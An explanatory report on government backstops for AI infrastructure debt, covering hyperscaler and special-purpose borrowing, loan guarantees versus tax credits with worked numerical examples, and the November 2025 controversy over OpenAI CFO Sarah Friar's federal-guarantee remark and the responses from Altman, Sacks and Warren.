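# Government backstops for AI infrastructure debt and the 2025 OpenAI controversy

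## What a government backstop for AI debt is

A government backstop for AI debt is a government's promise to cover losses or payments on money borrowed for AI data centers if the borrower cannot. These data centers hold the specialized computers used to train and run AI models, and their owners now pay for them largely with borrowed money. A backstop can be a signed contract or just a belief among lenders that the government would step in. The idea became controversial in November 2025, when Sarah Friar, chief financial officer of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, spoke of a federal guarantee for AI infrastructure. Critics attacked the remark online, and Friar soon recast it as a point about industry and government each playing a part, according to Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025).

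### Who borrows, and how much

The biggest borrowers are the large cloud companies, or hyperscalers: Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Through 2024 they covered most of their capital spending with cash from their operations. But in the quarter that ended in September 2026, Amazon's operations generated $42.4 billion while the company spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment, according to Moltzen's *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout’s Debt Challenge* (2026). Hyperscalers fill such gaps partly by selling bonds in their own names. *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (Dow Jones, 2026) reported that the Bank of England expects them to sell more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026.

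Hyperscalers do a lot of their borrowing through special-purpose companies, each of which exists to own a single project. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organization of central banks, describes the usual arrangement. Investors put in some money in exchange for ownership, or equity. The special-purpose company borrows the rest and builds the data center, a hyperscaler signs a long lease, and the rent pays the interest. The hyperscaler typically owns a minority stake and may also guarantee some of the payments. Most of the debt stays off the hyperscaler's balance sheet, and BIS calls this "shadow borrowing".

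Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana is the standard example. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80% of the venture, Meta owns 20%, and the project sold $27.3 billion of bonds, according to *The Next Fannie Mae Is Made of GPUs* (Feeley, 2026). Meta's first lease term is only four years, so to reassure bondholders, Meta gave a residual value guarantee, a promise to make up the difference if the campus turns out to be worth less than an agreed amount.

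Developers borrow too, usually to pay for construction before a tenant moves in. Specialist firms also borrow. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, owed $35.6 billion in mid-2026. The frontier labs, which train the most capable AI models, are moving toward debt financing as well. In June 2026 the asset managers Apollo and Blackstone set up a vehicle to raise $35 billion of debt, buy chips with it and lease them to Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs* (Rao, 2026) reported that bankers have also pressed the two labs to win investment-grade credit ratings, which mark a borrower as unlikely to default.

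The total amount of AI debt depends on what is counted. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reports figures that the US Federal Reserve published in November 2026. Issuance of debt tied to advanced computing had passed $680 billion by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023, and public debt outstanding exceeded $1.1 trillion. The issuance figure excludes some private placements, and a separate market estimate of $599 billion for 2026 uses different definitions, so EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) cautions against treating either number as part of the other.

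Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*, by the finance academic Stefan Hepp, breaks the debt down by type:

| Type of debt | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' own bonds | $520 billion |
| Loans and bonds for particular data centers | $250 billion |
| Private credit (loans from investment funds rather than banks) | $200 billion |
| Infrastructure and asset-backed securities | $60 billion |
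| Loans to specialist firms, secured on chips and other assets | $35 billion |

The private-credit line is Hepp's own estimate, since nobody publishes a total.

Technology companies have also made commitments that work much like debt. The Fed counted more than $3 trillion of these at seven companies: over $1 trillion in leases that have not started, and over $2 trillion in residual value guarantees and in contracts that oblige the buyer to pay whether or not it uses what it ordered. The European Central Bank, which added Anthropic to its sample and used a different method, counted more than $4 trillion, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*. These figures are maximum amounts, spread over many years and not discounted to present value. Adding them to the debt would count some money twice, because a hyperscaler's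 lease often supports another company's bond.

### Why lenders worry

A lender who finances an office building can expect the building to outlast the loan. Much of the money in an AI data center goes into GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing, and faster models displace them every two or three years. According to Feeley, renting an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, cost about $8 an hour in summer 2023, $1.70 in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. The first price is for on-demand use and the later ones are for one-year contracts, so comparing them overstates the fall. A like-for-like index dropped about 57% between late 2023 and October 2025. The partial recovery in 2026 suggests that old chips can hold some value when computing is scarce, though a lender could hardly count on scarcity when a borrower defaults.

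Repayment also depends on very few tenants, so their credit can affect the interest rate. In March 2026 CoreWeave borrowed at 2.25 percentage points above a benchmark rate. Later loans on broadly the same chips cost 4.5 and 5.5 points above it, and the customers behind the newest one had weak credit ratings or none. Some of that increase may reflect a worse market for all AI debt, since MarketWatch's *Data centers run on debt* (2026) found that borrowers in general were paying more to attract buyers. Still, the gap fits Feeley's reading that lenders care less about the chips than about who has promised to pay rent on them.

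Chip companies already provide private backstops to these lenders. In the $35 billion deal, Broadcom, which makes the chips, has promised to cover the shortfall if Anthropic stops paying and the chips sell for less than the debt. Nvidia has agreed to provide up to $105 billion in guarantees for OpenAI's leases at a campus in Ohio, which will take effect as each lease begins. Hepp points out that Broadcom's credit depends on selling AI chips, so its promise is worth least in the slump that would trigger it. A public guarantee's main advantage would be that a national government's ability to pay does not depend on chip sales in the same way.

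None of this shows that a backstop is needed to prevent a financial crisis. In Hepp's stress test, AI-linked shares lose $10 trillion to $14 trillion, but lenders lose only about $60 billion to $140 billion, and most of that falls on private-credit funds and the pension plans and endowments that invest in them. The Fed found close to $1 trillion of exposure at the largest US banks, but exposure is the amount at stake, and banks tend to be among the first creditors repaid. Hepp's results depend on assumptions about a market with poor disclosure and could change if borrowing keeps growing at the 2026 rate.

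### The instruments

A **loan guarantee** is a contract in which the government agrees to repay a lender some or all of a loan if the borrower defaults. The government pays nothing while the borrower keeps up its payments. It may charge a fee, but otherwise the profits of a successful project go to the owners.

In a direct public loan, the government provides the money itself upfront. It earns interest and loses whatever the borrower cannot repay. If the interest rate is below what private lenders would charge, the difference is a subsidy even if the loan is repaid in full. In the 1860s, the United States made 30-year, low-interest loans to the builders of the transcontinental railroad and also gave them land. Brookings notes that the railroads then sold private bonds secured on the same assets, so the government bore much of the risk while the owners kept the rewards.

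Governments can also act as customers by making purchase commitments, which are promises to buy something, such as computing time or electricity, on agreed terms. The government pays when the seller delivers or, under stricter contracts, even if it no longer wants the product. It gets the product but no share of the profit. Lenders value these commitments because they make the seller's future income more certain. Nvidia's $6.3 billion agreement to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity through early 2032 is a private-sector example.

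A tax credit costs the government money early on, whether or not the project later succeeds. The Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit (AMIC), a US credit for chip factories, lets a company subtract 35% of qualifying investment from its tax bill. If Congress extended that rate to data centers and the whole cost of a $10 billion project qualified, the Treasury would give up $3.5 billion. It would get no claim on the project in return, beyond ordinary taxes on any profits. A credit is therefore a subsidy rather than a backstop in the strict sense, though it reduces how much private investors have to risk.

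An equity stake, meaning ownership of shares, is the only one of these instruments that gives the public a full share of the gains. The government pays when it buys the shares. If the company fails, it must repay all its lenders before shareholders get anything, so the public can lose its whole investment before a bondholder loses anything.

The last type is the implicit guarantee, in which lenders believe the government would rescue a borrower even though it has promised nothing. The public collects no fee and pays only if there is a bailout, meaning public support for a company or its creditors after the company gets into financial trouble. Any public share of later gains depends on the terms of the rescue. Feeley predicts that AI debt will end up with an implicit guarantee. He argues that Washington already treats computing capacity as strategic and will not let large data centers shut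 down when a big tenant leaves. He compares the outcome to US mortgage lending after 2008.

A federal rescue is a forecast, and market prices so far provide little evidence for it. On November 30, 2026, a contract that pays out if CoreWeave fails to repay $10 million of debt cost about $2.3 million up front plus $500,000 a year for five years, according to Moltzen. Investors confident of a federal rescue would not pay that much for protection. They may still expect Washington to save the buildings and the larger companies while CoreWeave's creditors take losses, and the price of protection for one firm cannot rule that out.

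### A worked example

Suppose a company wants to build a $10 billion data center. Without government help, it borrows 60% of the cost at 9% interest and raises the other 40% as equity from investors who expect a 15% return. The capital then costs 0.6 × 9% + 0.4 × 15% = 11.4% a year, or $1.14 billion. The 9% rate is slightly high for a large company. In autumn 2026, Oracle sold 20-year notes at 8.65%, Meta at 7.35% and Microsoft at 6.15%.

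If the government guarantees the debt in full, lenders are in effect lending to the government, so they accept 5%, a round number for safe debt, and finance 80% of the project. The capital then costs 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 15% = 7.0% a year, or $700 million. Friar named both effects in 2025, a lower cost of financing and a higher loan-to-value, the share of an asset's value that debt finances. The company's interest bill falls from $540 million to $400 million, although it owes $2 billion more.

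The calculation holds the return on equity at 15% for simplicity. In practice, investors would probably ask for a higher return when equity makes up a smaller share of the funding. At 20%, the total cost would be 8.0%, still far below 11.4%.

But the risk remains. Suppose the company has a 20% chance of defaulting, and the data center would sell for $4 billion if it defaults.

| | No guarantee | Full guarantee |
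|---|---|---|
| Debt | $6 billion at 9% | $8 billion at 5% |
| Equity | $4 billion at 15% | $2 billion at 15% |
| Yearly cost of capital | $1.14 billion | $0.70 billion |
| Owners' loss in a default | $4 billion | $2 billion |
| Lenders' loss in a default | $2 billion | none |
| Government's loss in a default | none | $4 billion |

The government now guarantees $8 billion of debt. This is a contingent liability, a cost it bears only if a stated event happens. In a default, it pays the lenders $8 billion and recovers half from the sale. With a 20% chance of default and a 50% loss if one happens, its expected loss is 20% × 50% × $8 billion = $0.8 billion.

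US budget rules use that last kind of number. Before the 1990s, the budget showed no cost for a federal guarantee until the borrower defaulted. The Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990 requires agencies to estimate the credit subsidy cost, which is the expected lifetime cost to the government of a loan or guarantee, in today's money. Congress generally has to provide that amount before an agency can commit to the deal, unless the borrower pays it as a fee. Leaving aside discounting, the guarantee in the example would have a subsidy cost of $0.8 billion. If the borrower paid a fee of $0.8 billion, the guarantee would appear to cost nothing, even though the same $8 billion would be at stake. If the borrower then defaulted, the government would pay the remaining $3.2 billion of the loss under standing authority, without a new vote in Congress.

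The method is sensible for thousands of student loans, where defaults average out and past records are long, but it is less reliable for data centers. Hepp observes that nobody yet knows what a used GPU is worth. If the chips and buildings fetched only 20% of the debt instead of 50%, the expected loss would rise from $0.8 billion to $1.28 billion. Losses also wouldn't average out as neatly. Ten such guarantees would have a combined subsidy cost of $8 billion, but if all ten data centers depended on the same demand for AI and failed together, the government would face a 20% chance of losing $40 billion and an 80% chance of losing nothing.

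The official estimate also omits the extra amount private lenders charge because defaults cluster in bad times. By law, the estimate discounts future payments at the Treasury's own borrowing rates. In the example, private lenders wanted at least 4 percentage points more than the guaranteed rate. On $8 billion, that is $320 million a year, or $1.6 billion over five years, twice the expected loss. The Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress on costs, publishes "fair-value" estimates that include a market price for this risk, but the budget does not normally use them.

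A guarantee also creates moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears part of the loss. For example, the company might sign a riskier tenant at a higher rent, raising the chance of default from 20% to 30%. Without a guarantee, this would add $0.4 billion to the owners' expected loss and $0.2 billion to the lenders', so the lenders would either refuse or charge for the added risk. With the guarantee, it would add only $0.2 billion to the owners' expected loss. The government would bear the other $0.4 billion, and the lenders would have no reason to object. Agencies can reduce this problem by guaranteeing only part of a loan or by requiring the owners to put in more of their own money, but both give up some of the cheap financing that made the guarantee attractive.

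A guarantee may affect AI safety because it can change the government's incentives as well as the company's. In a pause, companies temporarily stop training or releasing more capable models, though they may still sell existing ones. If a pause lowered the expected demand for new data centers, some borrowers could default, and a government that had guaranteed their debt would share the loss. The government might then have a financial reason to keep AI companies spending even when there was a safety reason to pause.

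## The OpenAI finance chief's remark and its retraction

Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, raised the idea of a federal guarantee on Wednesday, November 5, 2025, at a Wall Street Journal technology conference in Napa, California, and withdrew it on LinkedIn the same night. On Thursday David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, ruled out a bailout. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then wrote a long post saying the company did not want guarantees for its data centers. *OpenAI Retreats On 'Government Backstop' For AI Spending As Outrage Ensues* (Low, 2025) reproduces the New York Times report that gives this order of events.

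### What Friar said

The exchange began with Friar saying that OpenAI can finance older chips more cheaply but wants to run its best models on the newest ones, according to TechCrunch's *Sam Altman says he doesn’t want the government to bail out OpenAI* (2025). To pay for the newest chips, the company was looking to banks, private equity and "maybe even" governments.

The Journal's interviewer, Sarah Krouse, asked Friar whether she meant a federal subsidy. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI Sarah Friar sparks firestorm* (2025) includes a transcript of the Journal's video, in which Friar replied that she meant "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". She said it would cut the cost of financing and raise the loan-to-value ratio. Krouse asked if this was a federal backstop for chip investment. "Exactly," Friar said. "And I think we're seeing that." She then praised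 the US government for understanding that AI is almost a national strategic asset, and mentioned competition with China.

Krouse then asked whether OpenAI was talking to the White House about formalizing such a backstop. Friar said the White House often asked for the company's expert view of the sector. When Krouse pressed for anything tangible, Friar said there was "nothing to announce" and nothing going on at the moment.

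Friar endorsed a federal guarantee and explained why it would be useful, but she did not say that OpenAI had asked for one. The Journal titled its clip "OpenAI CFO Would Support Federal Backstop for Chip Investments", which is about right. Some other coverage went further. Gizmodo's *Why Is the AI Czar Already Saying OpenAI Won’t Get a Bailout?* reported that she expected the government to provide a backstop, which the transcript doesn't support. Her most ambiguous phrase was "I think we're seeing that", which could mean that federal guarantees were already on their way, or only that Washington was friendly to AI, which she discussed next.

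### The retraction

Friar wrote on LinkedIn that night that OpenAI was "not seeking a government backstop for our infrastructure commitments." She said the word "backstop" had "muddied the point". She had meant that American strength in technology depends on building industrial capacity, with the private sector and government both playing their part.

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI walks back statement it wants a government 'backstop'* compared the post with the clip and found that industrial capacity was at most a minor theme in the original answer. In her retraction, Friar blamed only the word "backstop", but she had also said "guarantee", described its effect on loan terms and accepted Krouse's paraphrase, so the proposal would have been the same without that word. Her denial that OpenAI was seeking a backstop is more consistent with the clip, since she had already said that nothing was going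 on.

The retraction did not calm critics. Duffy, in *Why OpenAI went into crisis PR mode Thursday*, noted that investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion and that taxpayers would get no direct benefit if it succeeded. Mike O'Rourke, a market strategist at Jones Trading, called it absurd for OpenAI insiders to expect preferential borrowing rates while the value of their private shares grew at the public's risk.

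### Thursday's two posts

Sacks posted on Thursday morning that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He wrote that the United States had at least five major companies building frontier models, and that if one failed, others would take its place. He added that the administration did want to make permits and power generation easier to get. He also gave OpenAI the benefit of the doubt, saying he didn't think anyone had actually been asking for a bailout, according to ZeroHedge's *David Sacks Responds To OpenAI*.

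Sacks's argument works best for the failure of one badly run lab. If demand for AI fell and several labs got into trouble together, the survivors might not want a failed lab's data centers. Even if a competitor took over the failed lab's customers, lenders could lose money because the competitor would have no duty to take over the leases. Sacks addressed whether the country needs OpenAI, not whether it would let the lenders behind OpenAI's data centers take losses.

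Altman posted his response that afternoon. CIOL (2025) gives the fullest account of the post, including much more than the denial that made the headlines. The table lists his position on each kind of support, including one he addressed only in a second post on Friday.

| Form of support | Altman's position |
|---|---|
| Guarantees for OpenAI's data centers | OpenAI does not have them or want them |
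| Bailouts of companies that make bad decisions | Opposed, for OpenAI as well |
| Loan guarantees for US chip factories | OpenAI had discussed these with the government |
| Computing centers that a government builds and owns | Might make sense, if the government also gets the gains |
| Government purchases of large amounts of computing | Possible, with the government deciding how to use it |
| Aid to US makers of chips, turbines, transformers and steel | Welcome (Friday's post) |

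He wrote that "if we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail," and that other companies would carry on serving customers, according to The Star's *OpenAI discussed government loan guarantees for chip plants, not data centers* (2025).

Altman argued that chip factories should be treated differently because the country needs its own chip supply for national security, while a data center mainly benefits the company that uses it. This distinction has some merit, since a factory can sell to many buyers. But OpenAI is one of the largest buyers of AI chips, and cheaper financing for factories could lower the prices it pays.

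Sam Altman proposed a government-owned "strategic national reserve of computing power", according to The Standard's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure*. OpenAI also argues for "strategic compute" in a letter, comparing it to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the US government's emergency oil stock.

Government purchases are harder to distinguish from a backstop, because a long-term federal contract to buy OpenAI's computing capacity would reassure lenders much as a guarantee would. In the same post, Altman said that OpenAI might start selling capacity directly to companies and individuals, as an "AI cloud". He did not ask for a federal contract, but his denial does not rule one out.

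Altman posted again on Friday, after reporters wrote about an October 27 letter in which OpenAI had asked the White House for a wider tax credit and for loans or guarantees to manufacturers. He wrote that help for a domestic supply chain would be good for the whole industry, "including us", but was "super different than loan guarantees to OpenAI". ZeroHedge's *Sam Altman Denies OpenAI Needs A Government Bailout* (2025) quotes the post and treats the distinction as a dodge. The Decoder (2025) accepted that the requests were not a classic bailout, but pointed out that guarantees for the whole sector would still move risk to the public and would probably help a dominant company like OpenAI the most.

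The Decoder's objection is stronger because OpenAI had little debt of its own in 2025. Its partners had borrowed nearly $100 billion to build data centers for it, according to Financial Times reporting that Warren (2026) cites. A guarantee on a partner's loan would not be a guarantee to OpenAI, but OpenAI would benefit through lower rent. In his first post, Altman rejected guarantees "for OpenAI datacenters", which seems to exclude that arrangement. In his second, he contrasted industry aid with guarantees "to OpenAI", which is less clear.

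### The $1.4 trillion behind the alarm

Friar's words caused more trouble because OpenAI's spending plans looked unaffordable. Altman put the company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, or an average of $175 billion a year. That average was almost nine times the $20 billion that he expected annualized revenue, the current pace of sales projected over a full year, to pass by the end of 2025.

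OpenAI's commitments included $300 billion of computing from Oracle, $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft and at least 10 gigawatts of systems from Nvidia. Nvidia had promised to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI bought the systems. News reports also listed the $500 billion Stargate project with Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Because Oracle is involved in both Stargate and the $300 billion deal, adding up the amounts may count some spending twice.

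A few days before the conference, the investor Brad Gerstner asked Altman on a podcast how a company with $13 billion in revenue could afford $1.4 trillion in commitments. Altman offered to find a buyer for Gerstner's shares but did not explain where the money would come from. Friar's answer on Wednesday seemed to explain it.

Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, later estimated the gap between OpenAI's sales and its commitments. In a letter to Altman, she cited the company's reported sales targets of $100 billion in 2028 and $200 billion in 2030, and generously assumed sales of $200 billion a year from 2029 through 2033. Sales from 2028 through 2033 would then total $1.1 trillion, which is $300 billion less than the commitments.

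The result is a rough illustration at best. It leaves out about $90 billion of sales that OpenAI expected in 2026 and 2027 and assumes that revenue stops growing in 2030, but it also treats all sales as available for computing, ignoring salaries and other costs. Ignoring those costs is probably the more serious problem, unless growth continues well past the target, because OpenAI reportedly lost $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025 and did not expect a profit until 2030.

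Altman answered that sales would reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, with help from business customers, new consumer devices and robotics, and that the company might also raise more equity or debt. He considered waiting the greater danger because data centers take years to build and OpenAI was already limiting what customers could use. He conceded that the bet could be wrong and said that the market would then deal with it.

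It is also unclear how much of the $1.4 trillion was binding. Friar told the Journal that OpenAI could break even by "pulling back on investment" if it had to. Warren asked whether she meant deals already signed or only future ones. If OpenAI could cancel signed deals, the $1.4 trillion figure overstated its obligations, but its partners' lenders were carrying more risk than they may have thought. If it couldn't, slowing down would mean breaking contracts that supported other companies' debt.

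### "Insurer of last resort"

Critics soon found a remark that seemed to match Friar's: Altman had told the economist Tyler Cowen that the government would end up as AI's "insurer of last resort". Altman recorded that interview on October 17, almost three weeks before Friar's, according to the Conversations with Tyler transcript, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025). Gizmodo, however, put both interviews on the same day, which makes the remarks look coordinated.

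Cowen had asked about accidents, not debt. He said the US government helps insure nuclear power plants because people fear them even when they are safe, and he wondered whether AI companies would end up in the same position. Altman replied that once something gets "sufficiently huge", the federal government is in effect its insurer of last resort, "as we've seen in various financial crises". He expected AI's economic impact to be large enough for this to apply. But he said he meant it differently from Cowen and did not expect the government to write insurance policies. When Cowen said he worried about the government becoming the insurer of *first* resort, Altman replied, "I don't want that either."

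In his November 6 post, Altman said he had been thinking of catastrophes that only a government could handle, such as a huge cyberattack carried out with AI, and not of a company that had bought too many data centers. The transcript partly supports this, since the question was about insurance against harm and neither man mentioned OpenAI's borrowing. However, Altman's examples were financial crises and failing insurance companies, and his reason was the size of AI's economic impact, so the original remark was broader than his later account. PC Gamer took the remark to mean that letting a big enough company fail can hurt a country more than rescuing it. That is a reasonable reading, but Altman was predicting how governments behave and made no request.

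Cowen also asked how OpenAI was planning for a government that had begun taking shares in companies such as the chipmaker Intel. Altman said he could imagine the government becoming more involved, but that OpenAI tried to work with capitalism as it existed. By July 2026, OpenAI was in early talks about giving the Trump administration a 5% stake, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026).

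### What Washington did next

On Friday, November 7, unnamed US officials told Bloomberg that the administration had no plans to consider a backstop and that the idea was not on the table (*Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar*, 2025). Together with Sacks's post, this was as clear a refusal as OpenAI's critics could have hoped for that week. But the administration could easily reverse it, because the officials were describing its thinking at the time and their statements would not bind it in a crisis.

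Sacks raised new doubts on November 24, when he posted that AI-related investment accounted for half of GDP growth, that a reversal would risk a recession and that "we can't afford to go backwards". Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* quotes the post in full. Stocktwits, a news site for investors, reported the claim as half of GDP itself rather than half of its growth. The AI critic Gary Marcus noted that the post came only 18 days after Sacks's "no federal bailout", and in *A tale of two AI capitalisms* he took it as groundwork for a rescue.

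Sacks replied the next day that he was puzzled anyone could read it that way. He said he had already opposed a bailout and did not think one was needed. Jain notes in *David Sacks Clarifies He Remains Opposed To AI Bailouts* that the original post coincided with the launch of the Genesis Mission, a White House program to speed up federal research with AI, so Sacks may simply have been promoting the administration's policy.

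The two posts are compatible, because a government can refuse to rescue companies and still want investment to continue, for instance by granting permits faster. But in a slump they would favor different policies. If a fall in AI investment really would cause a recession, "others will take its place" offers little reassurance, because the economic damage comes from the lost spending and not from the loss of any one company. Lenders who believed the second post would have some reason to expect help despite the first, which would amount to an implicit guarantee.

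Sacks went further in May 2026, after leaving the czar's job for a seat on the president's council of science advisers. He wrote that stopping progress in AI would now be "equivalent to halting the U.S. economy", according to Stocktwits' *AI Spending Surge Could Add 3% To US GDP* (2026). Consistent with his claim, Fortune (2026) reported that computers and similar equipment, software, and research and development contributed 1.52 percentage points of the first quarter's 2% growth. That figure overstates AI's share because the categories include ordinary business software and drug research, and because the United States imports much of the hardware, which GDP subtracts elsewhere. Sacks based his case against stopping on growth alone, without pointing to federal money at risk.

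### Warren's letters

On November 18, Warren wrote to Sacks and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science policy director (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). She asked what support they planned for AI companies, whether they or their colleagues had discussed a backstop with OpenAI, and whether anyone had drawn up plans for an "explicit or implicit" one. She also alleged that OpenAI might be following "a deliberate strategy to entangle itself with the federal government" and the wider economy until the government had no choice but to rescue it. As evidence, she cited OpenAI's losses, its partners' debts and its requests for aid. These could make a rescue more likely, but they don't show that OpenAI intended that, since a company that simply expected fast growth would have signed many of the same deals.

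Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the White House for answers by December 1. It sent none, according to her office's *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (2026).

Warren sent her second letter to Altman on January 28, 2026. Its best point is that his denial rejected a backstop for OpenAI but not federal loans and guarantees for the AI industry as a whole. She asked him to list every form of aid OpenAI had requested for data centers and to give the dates and participants of any talks with the government about guaranteeing data center debt. She also asked how much a guarantee would reduce the company's interest costs and what OpenAI would do if its models stopped improving and demand fell short.

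In both letters, Warren called tax credits and loan guarantees important tools for supporting critical industries, but she objected that taxpayers would carry the risk while executives and investors kept the profits. She asked whether OpenAI would commit to sharing any gains from public support. She requested a reply by February 13, and OpenAI does not appear to have published one.

### A clumsy phrase or a trial balloon

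People who followed the episode disagree about whether Friar misspoke or was testing the public's reaction. Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, took the first view and wrote that she had set off the news cycle inadvertently. The transcript partly supports this. Her answer is full of false starts, she introduced governments with "maybe even", and she said soon afterwards that there was nothing to announce. She retracted the remark within hours. Albergotti also argued that technology companies, unlike banks, are never too big to fail. That is a reason to think OpenAI won't get a bailout, but it is little evidence of what Friar meant.

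OpenAI had talked to the government about guarantees for chip factories, and Krouse's question was about "chip investment", so Friar may have had factories in mind when she said "Exactly". This innocent reading would fit Altman's account but not the rest of the conversation, which was about how OpenAI could afford to keep using the newest chips. A guarantee that lets the buyer borrow more against those chips would solve that problem directly, unlike a guarantee for a factory.

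ZeroHedge, a financial blog harshly critical of OpenAI, called the remark "a carefully planted trial balloon" meant to get the public used to a future rescue. *Call Your Congresscritters* (Yves, 2025) reprinted an appeal in which Marcus likewise warned that the company was preparing for a federal bailout. Their better evidence is in two documents. The October letter was written just nine days before Friar spoke. ZeroHedge also cites a September white paper in which OpenAI supported loan guarantees so that AI companies could "confidently purchase US-made chips at scale". That is close to what Friar described, except for the condition that the chips be American.

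These documents make it hard to believe that Friar only chose the wrong word, but they do not show that anyone planned the remark. The quick retraction is consistent with both readings, because a company that had tested an unpopular idea would have dropped it just as fast. The policy writer Anton Leicht offered a third reading that fits the evidence better than either, writing in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* that Friar "said the quiet part out loud". On this view, she was improvising but accurately described something OpenAI would have liked.

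A record of OpenAI's meetings with the government could change that judgment. Altman said the discussions about guarantees concerned chip factories. If officials had also discussed guarantees for data centers before November 5, the trial-balloon reading would be much more plausible. Warren asked both the White House and OpenAI for the dates and attendees of such meetings, but neither has made that information public.

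## What OpenAI asked the US government for in writing

OpenAI's written requests are public, unlike its meetings with officials. Five documents from November 2024 to October 2025 deal with financing AI infrastructure. The last, a letter dated October 27, 2025, got most of the attention, but OpenAI made its most direct requests for help with data center debt in May and September.

### From power plants to data centers

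OpenAI used the word "backstop" a year before Friar did. Its infrastructure blueprint of November 13, 2024, proposed "government backstops for high-value AI public works", by which it meant energy projects (OpenAI, 2024). The government would promise to buy the energy or reduce lenders' risk in some other way, and private investors would then pay for construction. The owners of the power projects would benefit directly, though OpenAI needed the electricity. OpenAI named no law, agency or amount for these backstops. For power lines, fiber and gas pipelines, it proposed a new National Transmission Highway Act with its own funding.

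By March 2025 OpenAI wanted help for data centers too. As the White House prepared an AI Action Plan, OpenAI's head of global affairs wrote that "building data centers is capital-intensive, particularly for newcomers" who compete with hyperscalers (Lehane, 2025). He supported a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund), "government offtake and guarantees", and tax credits and loans that would provide credit enhancement (anything that makes a loan safer for the lender). Offtake is a commitment to buy what a project produces, in this case computing power. Lehane did not say whether the guarantees would cover purchases or debt, but he wrote that they would give the government computing power and show markets that demand existed, which sounds more like purchases.

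Lehane cited only one existing legal authority for infrastructure, Title I of the Defense Production Act, which lets the government move certain orders to the front of a manufacturer's queue. He wanted that priority for data centers' turbines, transformers and switchgear. This would cost taxpayers little, but other buyers would wait longer.

The May submission went further and has received much less attention. The Energy Department was considering letting companies build AI data centers on federal land. Park (2025), OpenAI's head of US and Canada policy, asked the department for low-interest loans, purchase guarantees and cost-sharing "to shore up project balance sheets". He suggested an "AI Supercomputer loan facility" that would pool money from several agencies and lend it on standard terms as senior debt, which borrowers must repay before their other debts.

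Park wanted this support for projects on and off federal land, and he presented it as help for "newer entrants". He did not name a statute that would authorize the facility. He also asked for 100% bonus depreciation, a tax rule that lets a company deduct the full cost of equipment in the year it starts using it.

### Guarantees for chip buyers

In September 2025, OpenAI asked the US government to expand federal loan guarantees so that AI companies could buy US-made chips. Its paper *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025) argued that the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 had subsidized chip factories without assuring them of customers. With a guarantee, a buyer could borrow more cheaply and commit to larger orders, which would give manufacturers a reason to build more factories.

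OpenAI listed "reducing financing costs for AI companies procuring high-cost chips" among the benefits. The borrower would be the company buying the chips. OpenAI noted that East Asia makes most of the world's advanced chips, so the requirement to buy American would have limited the program at first.

OpenAI cited no existing authority for these guarantees. It did point to existing federal lenders for energy projects linked to AI: the Energy Department's loan office, the Export-Import Bank and the International Development Finance Corporation.

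### The October letter

Most of Lehane's (2025) 11-page letter to Kratsios at the White House is about electricity, permits, job training and the government's use of AI. Its main proposal was a national target of 100 gigawatts of new energy capacity a year. Lehane wrote that the United States added 51 gigawatts in 2024, while China added 429.

The requests for money come under the heading of strengthening American industry. Lehane asked Kratsios's office to work with Congress to extend the AMIC to four more areas:

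- the supply chain for making chips
- grid components, such as transformers and the steel in them
- the production of AI servers
- AI data centers

The existing credit covers factories that make chips or chipmaking equipment, so the White House could not grant this request without Congress. Lehane also praised the administration for "extending" the credit, which was only partly right. According to Leddy's *Bipartisan push for semiconductor credit extension, expansion*, the 2025 tax law raised the rate from 25% to 35% but left the deadline at the end of 2026.

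In the next paragraph of the letter, the one that mentions loan guarantees, Lehane asked for grants, cost-sharing agreements, loans or guarantees for manufacturers, especially in markets that China distorts, such as copper, aluminum, electrical steel and rare earths. He wrote that direct funding could also shorten the wait for transformers, cables and other grid equipment. He suggested starting with the Energy Department's loan office and Title III of the Defense Production Act, which allows federal funding for domestic production. He did not ask for guarantees for data center developers or chip buyers.

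Lehane's letter also asked for federal loans and grants for transmission lines, partly through the Agriculture Department's program for rural utilities. He proposed a strategic reserve of metals and chip materials, whereas Altman suggested one of computing power ten days later. He also proposed a "Classified Stargate", in which private investors and the government would jointly build data centers for secret government work. The letter uses the word "backstop" to refer to federal regulators' authority to approve power lines when states obstruct them.

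### A tax credit compared with a guarantee

Lehane wrote that a broader AMIC would "lower the effective cost of capital", and Friar said the same of a guarantee. The two can look similar to a developer, as the $10 billion data center from the earlier worked example shows. If all of the spending qualifies, the credit pays $3.5 billion and private investors supply the other $6.5 billion at the same 11.4% as before. The guarantee covers $8 billion of debt, with a 20% chance of default and a sale that recovers half.

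| | 35% tax credit | Full loan guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's yearly cost of capital | $0.74 billion | $0.70 billion |
| Government's cost if the project succeeds | $3.5 billion | none |
| Government's cost if it defaults | $3.5 billion | $4 billion |
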